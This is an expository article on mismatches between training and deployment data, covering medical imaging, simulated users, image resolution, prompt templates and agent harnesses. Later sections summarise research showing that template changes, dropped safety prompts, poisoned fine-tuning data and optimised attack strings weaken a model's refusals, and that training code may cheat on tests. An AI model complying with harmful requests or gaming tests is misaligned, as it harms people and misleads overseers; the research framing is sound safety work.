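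Later results were good for the photos that the system could grade. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. In India the system has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 of them from 45 sites and found that the system detected 97.0% of severe cases among gradable photos.

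But the system still classed 20.9% of the Indian photos as ungradable. Human graders did so for only 13.1%, so many of these photos may need better cameras or lighting. The remaining gap of about 8 points depends on the threshold, which Google made strict to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses. Among patients over 60, 32.5% had an ungradable photo, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest clouded eyes and pupils that don't open fully as possible reasons. A training set of clear photos will therefore tend to contain too few older patients.

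A quality check can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a field test of other software in India, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The software flagged only about 4 of those 50 and gave a result for the others. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens in front of the retina.

A change of camera can affect a model's performance more than a change of clinic. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a model built for hospital images, which experts take with a table-top camera after widening the pupil with drops. The test images came from field workers in India, who went from house to house with a handheld camera and didn't use drops. Among 20,489 eyes, the model identified only 63% of those that needed a referral, and 30% of the eyes it marked for referral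 needed one.

*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports a model trained on handheld photos taken by field workers at 20 Indian sites. It detected 94% of the cases that needed a referral and correctly cleared 96% of the others. This is good evidence that handheld photos contain enough information for the task, but weaker evidence that matching the camera caused the whole improvement, because the model was different too. The test photos also came from the same collection as the training photos, so the problem might return with another camera.

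### Simulated users and real ones

Many developers of chatbots and search tools now ask language models to imitate users, but the imitations are usually too wordy and too polite. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to write tersely, and even examples of real messages, changed such averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated from real conversations with an AUC of at least 0.85. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random simulated conversation as more artificial than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

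More capable models do not necessarily imitate people better. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) used a statistical distance to compare behaviour in conversations about coding. The distance was 0.32 for real users, 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Differences between test queries and real ones can lead a developer to build the wrong system. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search assistant of the Danish National Encyclopedia. The assistant can search for the user's words directly, or use a much slower method in which a language model writes an imaginary article and the assistant searches for texts that resemble it. Tests with model-written queries suggested that over 90% of queries needed help from a language model. With real queries, the direct search found sources for 72.2%, so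 only 27.8% needed that help.

Real users typed an average of 7 words, often just a topic such as "human anatomy" that matched an article's title. The synthetic queries averaged 10–20 words and used a wider vocabulary. Even when the synthetic queries were shortened to keywords, the slow method found sources for 32.9 percentage points more of them than the direct search did, compared with 14.2 points for real queries. A developer who matched only the length of real queries would therefore still have overestimated the need for the slow method.

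Synthetic questions can also cover the wrong topics. A model that writes questions from a set of documents tends to cover all of them, and every question has an answer in the documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), real people kept asking about the same few pages, and nearly half of their questions required live information or a refusal. A program that returned the five most popular pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real questions but 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

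Simulated users can also make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service agents succeeded with 63.6% of real people but with up to 77.8% of simulated customers. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes.

The clearest evidence about training comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant practises conversations and learns to produce those that receive high scores. They used the same scoring method for every copy and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on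 messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

Training the assistant with the role-playing model raised its score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants during writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the original in only 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original in 58.1% of comparisons.

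Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to a distribution shift. Real users rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get frustrated, and the role-playing model rarely did. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator brought a significant gain, but enlarging the role-playing model did not. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the more realistic simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on guessing what the user wants. The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, so a stronger one might depend less on the simulator.

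Supervised fine-tuning on generated text carries a similar risk. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) replaced more and more of the real training examples with generated ones while keeping the training set the same size. As the generated share grew, the training set became less like the real data. Performance on story completion fell, and the paper suggests this shift as a possible reason.

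### A mismatch that the training method creates

Training can introduce a mismatch even if all the photos come from the same source. To add variety to a dataset, developers of image classifiers usually have the software cut a random rectangle from each training photo and resize it to a fixed number of pixels. At test time and in live use, the software instead shrinks the whole photo and cuts out the centre. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this makes objects look larger in training than in use.

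For example, a photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels might show a dog 200 pixels wide, and the network might need an input of 224 by 224 pixels. In training, the random crop covers between 8% and 100% of the photo's area. In use, the software shrinks the photo to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224.

| | Side of the region used | Scaling factor | Width of the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, smallest crop (8% of the area) | 283 | 224 / 283 = 0.79 | 158 pixels |
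| Training, half of the area | 707 | 224 / 707 = 0.32 | 63 pixels |
| Training, whole photo | 1,000 | 224 / 1,000 = 0.224 | 45 pixels |
| Live use | 875 | 256 / 1,000 = 0.256 | 51 pixels |

The general formula for a square photo and a square crop is

size in use / size in training = σ · (K_image / K_train)

where σ is the side of the training crop as a fraction of the photo's side, K_image is the size to which the software shrinks the whole photo in use (256) and K_train is the size of the training input (224). For a crop of half the area, σ is 0.707 and the ratio is 0.81. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) calculates that the average crop covers 54% of the area, so this case is typical. Averaged over all crops, objects in use have about 80% of their training size.

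This matters because a convolutional network has to learn from examples what dogs of each size look like. It can cope with a dog that has moved to the left because it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the picture, but it has no comparable mechanism for a dog that appears smaller.

The simplest remedy is to use larger pictures after training. Pictures must be 1.25 times as wide to cancel a ratio of 0.8, which means about 280 pixels instead of 224. Touvron and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a widely used network, after training it on 224-pixel pictures. Its accuracy was 77.0% on test pictures of 224 pixels, 78.4% at 288 pixels and 76.6% at 448 pixels.

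As a side effect, larger pictures change the values that reach the network's final layer, but short fine-tuning can correct this. Near its end, the network averages each detector's output over a grid of positions, which is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel picture and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. Averages over more positions are less extreme and less often exactly zero, so the final layer receives numbers outside the range it was trained on. The researchers therefore continued training only the last layers, using the same photos but preparing and sizing them as in live use. Accuracy reached 79.0% at 384 pixels. Objects are larger at that size than in an average training crop, so some of the gain probably comes from finer detail and not from matching the sizes.

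The repair needs no new data and can save time. A network trained at 128 pixels, with its last layers then fine-tuned at 224, reached 77.1% accuracy after 124 hours, while one trained at 224 pixels throughout reached 77.0% after 134 hours. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) later applied the method to EfficientNet, a newer type of network, and its smallest version scored 0.5 points higher than with the best previous training method.

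An ordinary test score already includes this loss, because test photos go through the same preparation as live ones. The 77.0% was correct, but developers could overlook the problem because they couldn't tell from that number that the same network could do better.

### What data from the place of use can secure

Fine-tuning the last layers on the old photos is not enough when the data come from another place. The obvious solution is to collect new photos on site, but this is expensive for a company with hundreds of sites. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, tested whether Amazon could avoid most of this work by training only in a laboratory. Their models inspect the forks of lifts that carry goods between floors. A model locates the parts of a fork in a picture, and a fixed rule then checks whether their spacing is normal.

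The team tried to make the warehouse images resemble the laboratory images. They chose a frontal camera view that showed one fork against a plain wall, and the camera took an image only when a fork passed through a set area. The team trained three models on 5,866 laboratory images and then used them to classify 1,089 images from a working warehouse.

| Model | Detection score in the laboratory | Accuracy in the warehouse | False alarms in the warehouse |
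|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% | 6.6% |

The laboratory scores differed by just over one point and did not show that one model would raise an alarm for almost every fork. Even a small set of labelled pictures from the warehouse would have shown this. Liu and colleagues think Grounding DINO did better because it uses a transformer, a different type of network from the other two. But only one model in the comparison used a transformer, so its other features could equally be the reason.

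In each row, accuracy and false alarms add up to 100%, which can only happen if all the warehouse images showed normal forks. A program that always answered "normal" would have scored 100%. The 93.4% therefore measures how often the model avoids a false alarm, but not whether it would notice a bent fork. Faults are rare in a working warehouse, so engineers may have to collect thousands more pictures there before one shows a broken fork. A laboratory remains useful for testing fault detection because engineers can bend a fork there on purpose.

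The test also covered less than its 1,089 images suggest, because they all came from 20 forks in one lift, about 54 per fork. The paper proposes reporting a fault only after two alarms for the same fork and predicts that this will reduce false alarms to zero, but the team did not test it. At a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, a normal fork would average between three and four false alarms in 54 images. If the errors were independent, 88% of normal forks would have at least two. The rule could work only if the two alarms had to occur close together, and even then it would fail if something about one fork, such as a reflection, caused the same error every time.

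Data alone can't make up for some differences between sites. At another warehouse, wires prevented the team from placing a camera near the floor. A fisheye camera mounted on the wires could not see some parts of the fork, and other parts appeared against such varied backgrounds that the team estimated it would need more than 100,000 training images. Pictures from the first warehouse would have been little help.

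Developers can collect data on site before anyone relies on the model. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a shadow-mode trial with real mammograms at 12 screening sites in London. The researchers watched for distribution shifts and adjusted the threshold at which the system would recall a woman for further tests. Such a trial can reveal an unfamiliar scanner or too many recalls, but not how staff will behave once they use the results. The Thai nurses, for example, began retaking and editing photos that the system had rejected.

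Data from live use also depend on what people choose to record. If a warehouse keeps only the pictures that led to complaints, nobody can calculate an error rate, because the number of pictures without complaints is missing. Lin and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. A company that drives more miles has more opportunities for crashes, so crash counts alone do not show whose cars are safer. The developers of the eye-screening system in India drew about 400 random images each quarter from all uses of the system, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. But the published results include only the photos on which all three graders reached a consensus.

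## Prompt format in fine-tuning and in use

A language model can receive different input in training and in use even if the users and their questions stay the same. Software surrounds each message with fixed text and markers, called a prompt template, before passing it to the model. The developer picks a template for the fine-tuning examples, and the live service may use a different one. The difference is easy to miss because the answers usually remain fluent.

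### From a message to tokens

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages from the user and the assistant. The list may begin with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. The template joins the list into one text and marks where each message starts and ends. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives only these numbers. For a language model, the template and the tokenizer together are the preprocessing function g.

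Here is one message under two templates made of ordinary words. The Alpaca template takes its name from a fine-tuned model built at Stanford.

| | Bare text template | Alpaca template |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Question: | Below is an instruction that describes a task. (A second sentence asks for a suitable response.) Instruction: |
| Message | What is 12 × 3? | What is 12 × 3? |
| After the message | Answer: | Response: |

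Chat templates use markers instead of such headings, or in addition to them. The template for Meta's Llama 2 puts the user's message between two short tags in square brackets. Many other models use special tokens, each with its own numerical ID, to open or close a message.

hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* gives two examples in which a single-character difference can change the token sequence. In one, a fine-tuning program and a live server should both produce the word "Ok", a line break and a marker that opens the next message.

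| | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| Training | 6504 (Ok), 13 (line break), 32001 (marker) |
| Live use | 6504 (Ok), 32001 (marker) |

The fine-tuning program converts "Ok" and its line break into token numbers, converts the marker separately, and then joins the numbers. The server joins the text first and converts it all at once, which loses the line break because this tokenizer drops any line break right before the marker. A developer who prints the server's text before conversion will still see the line break. To find the fault, the developer has to check the token numbers or convert them back into text.

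The other example is an extra space. Llama 2's tag begins with a square bracket, which is token 29961 directly after the start of the text but token 518 after a space. Axolotl, a popular fine-tuning program, produced 518, while the template from the software company Hugging Face produced 29961. The model has separate learned values for each token, even though the bracket looks the same to a person.

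Developers can also duplicate the marker that starts the sequence. Many templates already include it, and the tokenizer adds another if it treats the finished text as ordinary input. If the marker that opens the assistant's answer is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. If the training examples lacked the marker that ends an answer, the model may not stop after its answer and may go on to write the user's next message.

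Missing markers can also weaken a model's refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, sent harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had learned to refuse them. It complied with 17.7% of the requests when they had the complete template, 48.8% when the markers for user and assistant were missing, and 32.1% when there was no template. An incomplete template was therefore worse than none for this model, but for a small Llama model, having no template was worse.

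A system prompt can disappear without any change to the application. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's code for Llama 2 originally added a safety prompt by default, but an update removed it to make the model more helpful. A developer who fine-tuned with the old version and deployed with the new one would have lost the prompt. A prompt can also be added without the developer intending it, since the tokenizer for MosaicML's MPT chat models inserts a default system prompt if the developer supplies none.

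### Why a new skill depends on the format

Fine-tuning makes the correct answer more probable after the exact sequence of tokens that came before it. For a question q and an answer with the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | T(q), a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where T(q) is the question inside its template. If T is the same in every example, the data contain no information about what the model should do with the same question in another template. One model might learn to solve problems step by step, and another might learn to do so only after the heading "Response:". Both would have the same loss, and the same score on held-out examples in that template. What a real model learns is usually somewhere in between and depends on its earlier training.

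The correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on the template, so a change of template is a covariate shift. But importance weights can't correct for it, because no training input used the new template.

### Five templates in training and in use

Lyu and colleagues measured how far a skill carries over from one prompt template to another. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with each of five templates and tested every copy under all five. The training data came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

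Two of the templates, bare text and Alpaca, are from the table above. The plain chat template puts "Question:" and the problem between Llama 2's tags, and the Alpaca chat template adds the same tags to the Alpaca text. The safety chat template is the plain chat template with Meta's safety prompt, an instruction to be as helpful as possible but to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three training runs. Each row is a training template and each column a template in use.

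| Trained with | Bare text | Alpaca text | Plain chat | Alpaca chat | Safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.31 | 9.10 | 20.32 | 20.62 | 6.52 |
| Bare text | 32.98 | 27.02 | 31.94 | 27.02 | 23.76 |
| Alpaca text | 6.06 | 33.99 | 21.31 | 32.22 | 23.98 |
| Plain chat | 25.12 | 20.82 | 33.39 | 24.74 | 30.00 |
| Alpaca chat | 7.48 | 32.52 | 15.57 | 33.08 | 21.76 |
| Safety chat | 20.87 | 29.34 | 31.59 | 31.01 | 33.51 |

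The highest score in every column is where the training template matches the test template. The five matched scores are all between 32.98% and 33.99%, so it hardly mattered which template the researchers chose as long as they used the same one for training and testing. The twenty mismatched combinations average 24.2%.

The model trained with the Alpaca text had the worst result, solving only 6.06% of the problems in the bare text template, where the original model had solved 15.31%. In its own template, it solved 33.99%. A developer who tested only in bare text would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model worse at mathematics. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which takes the last number in the response as the answer, so a model that solved the problem and then went on to another would get no credit.

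In some cases, the wording of a template mattered more than the tags. Adding tags to the Alpaca text lowered the Alpaca model's score by less than 2 points. The loss also depended on which template was used for training. A model trained on bare text solved 31.94% of problems in plain chat, while a model trained in plain chat solved only 25.12% in bare text. The loss is therefore hard to predict from how similar two templates look.

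Using the same prompt format in training and in use may not give the best accuracy if the test questions differ in type from the training examples. In a single run, Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on OpenOrca, a broad collection of questions with reasoned answers, and tested it on separate multiple-choice questions. The model answered 53.0% of the easier questions correctly with the safety prompt in both stages, and 66.0% when it was trained in plain chat and the safety prompt was added only in use.

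### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

Llama 2-Chat had learned to refuse harmful requests before this fine-tuning. To measure how much of that behaviour remained, Lyu and colleagues wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests for malware, illegal drugs, phishing messages and disinformation. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. The next table gives the percentage of responses rated 5 for each of the three chat templates.

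| Trained with | Plain chat | Alpaca chat | Safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Bare text | 7.83 | 9.42 | 0.42 |
| Alpaca text | 4.92 | 11.00 | 0.08 |
| Plain chat | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca chat | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety chat | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

The mathematics problems contained nothing harmful, but harmful compliance rose in every row. It was highest where the templates matched. With the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and use, it rose from 0% to 18.08%, and with plain chat in both, it reached 11.00%. The model fine-tuned with the safety prompt complied less often, at 6.83%, when the prompt was removed in use.

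Lyu and colleagues suspected that a model which learns to follow instructions under one template will also follow harmful instructions more readily under that template. In the safety chat examples, the safety prompt always precedes a helpful answer and never a refusal, so it may stop signalling caution. If the prompt is left out of training, its earlier effect is more likely to survive.

The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one in use, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (PTST). With plain chat in training and the safety prompt in use, harmful compliance was 1.08%, or about 4 of the 400 requests instead of 72. Accuracy was 30.00% instead of 33.51%. (A more radical method trains with prompts that ask for bad behaviour and removes them before use.)

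A mismatch between the training and deployment prompts is not enough to keep a model safe. The model trained in plain chat became more harmful under the Alpaca chat template, complying with 20.50% of harmful requests. Swapping one safety prompt for another didn't solve the problem either. A model trained with Meta's safety prompt complied with 6.92% of the requests when used with Self-Reminder, a template that tells the model to be responsible both before and after the user's message. The model trained in plain chat complied with 0.17% under Self-Reminder and had an accuracy of 31.26%, both better than its results with Meta's prompt.

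The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and with Mistral 7B. Each cell in the table below gives math accuracy, then harmful compliance on DirectHarm4.

| Template in training → in use | Llama 2-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning → safety chat | 6.52 / 0.00% | 69.45 / 0.75% | 28.13 / 4.50% |
| Plain chat → plain chat | 33.39 / 11.00% | 72.71 / 22.75% | 51.25 / 77.25% |
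| Safety chat → safety chat | 33.51 / 18.08% | 73.09 / 27.00% | 51.86 / 48.00% |
| Plain chat → safety chat (PTST) | 30.00 / 1.08% | 72.40 / 4.50% | 51.55 / 19.00% |

PTST lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral by less than one point compared with using the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and use, but it did not fully restore their refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with harmful requests six times as often as before fine-tuning, and Mistral still complied with almost a fifth of them. Fine-tuning Mistral on bare text and adding the safety prompt in use lowered its compliance rate to 5.75%, with an accuracy of 49.36%.

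The choice of test also affects how serious the problem appears. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, Llama 2-Chat complied with only 0.32% when fine-tuned and tested with the safety prompt. A developer who relied on AdvBench would have missed most of the damage. But DirectHarm4 covers categories chosen because fine-tuned models often failed on them, so its percentages don't describe harmful requests in general.

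Another common remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Adding 2,483 of them reduced harmful compliance on DirectHarm4 to 2.5%, even with the safety prompt in both stages. The examples worked less well on requests in an unfamiliar form. Lyu and colleagues assembled 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With the safety prompt in both stages, the model complied with 38 of these requests when trained without the refusals and 12 when trained with them. With PTST, it complied with 5 and 4, respectively.

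PTST is weaker against deliberate attacks. When the team added strings that an algorithm had optimised to break Llama 2-Chat's refusals, the PTST model complied with 15% of harmful requests, compared with 2% for the original model under the safety prompt. The method also works only if the developer controls the template. If users can delete the safety prompt, they can recreate the setup with plain chat in both fine-tuning and use, in which the model complied with 11% of harmful requests.

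### Does the explanation hold for newer models?

Budathoki and colleagues tested a related idea in distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each next token. They trained each of three students twice on the same harmless instructions, once with the model's own chat template and once as raw text without markers, then tested every version with the chat template. The first number in each cell measures how closely the responses overlap with reference answers, and the second measures harmful compliance on the HarmBench benchmark.

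| Student | Before training | Trained on raw text | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.84 / 12.18% | 24.75 / 29.81% | 29.03 / 39.75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.35 / 11.56% | 23.63 / 14.25% | 30.18 / 19.56% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.46 / 17.69% | 23.96 / 17.81% | 28.95 / 30.81% |

The mismatch preserved more refusals in all three models, but the students also learned less. Gemma gained 1.3 points in overlap when trained on raw text and 7.8 when trained with the chat template. This suggests a simpler explanation, that training on raw text has less effect, good or bad, on how the model behaves in chat.

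Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because one Llama model had higher overlap and lower harmful compliance than another. But they trained the two models with different methods, so the comparison is inconclusive. The Llama 2-Chat results are better evidence against the explanation. In those results, PTST removed most of the harmful compliance, while accuracy was 30.00% compared with a possible 33.51%, so the skill carried over to the new template much better than the harmful compliance did.

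Other results fit the original explanation less well. If training weakens refusals mainly under its own template, students trained on raw text should be more harmful than those trained with the chat template when both are tested on raw text. They were in only two of six comparisons. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma complied with 71.5% of raw-text requests after training with the chat template and 41.0% after training on raw text. Training with the chat template had weakened its refusals in both formats. None of these tests added a safety prompt, so they help assess the explanation for PTST but do not directly test whether PTST works.

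The teacher's template mattered as well. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 2.3 points when only Gemma's student used the chat template, by 0.9 when only the teacher used it, and by 35.3 when both did. The large increase therefore seems to come from the combination, although Budathoki and colleagues name the student's template as the main cause.

They also looked for changes inside the models. For each layer of a network, they subtracted its average internal values for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. The result is a "refusal direction" that separates the two groups. They compared the directions before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical. It was 0.97 to 0.99 after training on raw text and 0.53 to 0.75 after training with the chat template. But a model can keep its refusal direction almost unchanged and still refuse less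 often. After raw-text training, Llama's similarity was 0.97, yet its compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench more than doubled.

When half the examples were in each format, Gemma reached an overlap of 29.60, nearly the full gain, but complied with 38.9% of the SORRY-Bench requests. That is less than the 51.4% with only the chat template but about twice the 19.2% with only raw text. For Llama, the same mixture gave 23.1% on HarmBench, lower than with either format alone.

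Irregular results like Llama's may be partly due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained the same small Llama model five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, harmful compliance ranged from 73% to 82%. A difference of a few points between single runs therefore means little. The fall from 18.08% to 1.08% under PTST is much larger, and each figure is an average of three runs.

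The training answers matter as well as the template. Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with ones the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these weakened refusals far less than fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from answers whose content or style is new to the model.

### Repairing a model without knowing the attacker's template

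The template matters in a different way if an attacker has put harmful examples into the training data. A company might download a dataset that teaches a model to write database queries, without knowing that it also contains harmful requests with compliant answers. After training, the company notices the problem and wants to restore the model's refusals, but it doesn't know which template the attacker used.

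Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* and compared several ways to repair a model. Their own method, ROPD, uses two teachers. The model learns to match the probabilities of the original, safe model on harmful requests, and it learns database tasks from the attacked model, which has the desired skill.

In one experiment, the attack on Llama 2-Chat used the model's normal chat template and raised harmful compliance to 62.1%. All the repairs also used the normal template. The researchers then tested the repaired models in the normal template and in a minimal one.

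| Method of repair | Harmful compliance, chat template | Harmful compliance, minimal template |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never attacked | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Two teachers (ROPD) | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Correcting internal representations (SSRD) | 3.1% | 22.3% |
| Adding a "safety vector" to the weights (RESTA) | 6.3% | 24.1% |
| Extra training on refusals (soft-SFT) | 6.3% | 36.4% |
| Restoring some original weights (rollback) | 30.9% | 42.3% |

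Guo and colleagues conclude that all the repairs depend on the template and that a user can undo them by changing the prompt. This is convincing for soft-SFT and rollback, but less so for ROPD. The original model, Llama 2-Chat, also complied with 18.6% of the requests in the minimal template, so ROPD almost restored its original behavior. Most of ROPD's apparent failure was a weakness the model already had.

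Repair was much less effective when it used a different template from the one used in testing. Guo and colleagues applied ROPD with the minimal template to the same attacked model and tested the result in the chat template. Harmful compliance was 41.6% with 512 training examples and still 26.0% with 6,500, whereas repair in the chat template reached 2.4% with only 1,500. The researchers argue that more data can't close this gap, but this may be too strong because the rate was still falling at 6,500 examples.

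This recommendation is compatible with PTST, which recommends a mismatch, because the two involve teaching different things. Refusals should be strong under the template that users will encounter, so it makes sense to teach them under that template. Mathematics examples contain no refusals, and pairing them with the safety prompt can weaken the prompt's effect. Both recommendations assume that training changes a model most under the template used in training, which the distillation results only partly support. All the open models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effects in current large models is uncertain.

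### The software around the model

For a model that works in many steps, the template is only part of the input format. The software around the model, often called a harness, determines what the model receives before each step, including how much of its earlier work it can still use. A harness that differs from the one used in training can make a capable model look weak.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The model must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the poor result to the benchmark's standard harness.

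OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act and to keep this reasoning for later steps. If a conversation gets too long, the software summarises it. The standard harness instead deleted the private reasoning after every action and discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still read its recent moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

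ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had chosen a simple harness so that models from all companies would play under equal conditions. In September 2026 it began publishing a second result from a harness adapted to each provider. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, compares the two results for a newer model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model reasons.

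| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapted harness, but moved it between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. Anyone who saw only the standard results might have attributed a memory problem to the model's reasoning.

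The gap was still large in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A mismatch with training may not explain the whole gap, because the adapted harness also preserves more information. A person who forgot their plans after every move would play worse too. Separating the two causes would require training a model with the standard harness and testing it in both.

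ARC Prize defends the standard harness because a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and because it allows a direct comparison between companies. A developer who wants to know how well a product will work needs the result for the harness the product uses. Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's *Results* lists, in the same column, 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which used the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6, which used the adapted one. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

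## Training prompts that are removed before use

Pure Tuning, Safe Testing leaves the safety prompt out of training and adds it in use. In inoculation prompting, the developer does almost the opposite, fine-tuning with a prompt that asks for bad behaviour and removing it before deployment. The method is meant for training data that teach something useful together with something unwanted, when separating the two would be too expensive. For example, a collection of Python solutions may help a model learn the language even though many of them were written to cheat on their tests.

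Two teams published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Both found that their models learned much less of the unwanted behaviour. Later work showed that the behaviour can return when a deployment prompt resembles the one used in training.

### How the prompt changes what a model learns

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach GPT-4.1 to write in capital letters, but their training data paired mathematics problems in English with solutions in Spanish, all in capitals. They placed the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before each problem, fine-tuned the model in the usual way, and tested it on general requests without the prompt. The model answered in English and often in capitals, although no training answer was in English. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish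 with normal letters.

Training changes a model most where the model gave the training answer a low probability. Suppose a model is trained on English questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a prompt that calls for Spanish, a Spanish answer is unlikely, so training makes Spanish more likely in general. If the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." is added during training, Spanish is already likely, and training does little to change which language the model uses. Capital letters are still unlikely, so the model learns to use them.

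Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with invented associations. They first trained a small model to speak German after the prompt "You are Alice." and Spanish after "You are Bob." Then they trained it only on German answers. If the prompt during this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant.", the model began to speak German as Bob too, but if it was "You are Alice.", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading to other prompts, so it had worked only because the model had already learned to associate Alice with German.

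### A formula for choosing the prompt

The other October paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, puts the idea into a simple formula. Let T be how strongly a model shows a trait. Assume that training succeeds, so that under the training prompt the trait reaches T*, its level in the training data. A fraction k of that change carries over to use without the prompt:

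T(after, no prompt) = T(before, no prompt) + k · [T* − T(before, with prompt)]

Suppose a coding model cheats on 5% of tasks, every training example cheats (T* = 100%), and k is 1.

| Prompt in training | Cheating under that prompt before training | Change made by training | Predicted cheating in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95 points | 100% |
| Weak request to cheat | 40% | 60 points | 65% |
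| Strong request to cheat | 95% | 5 points | 10% |

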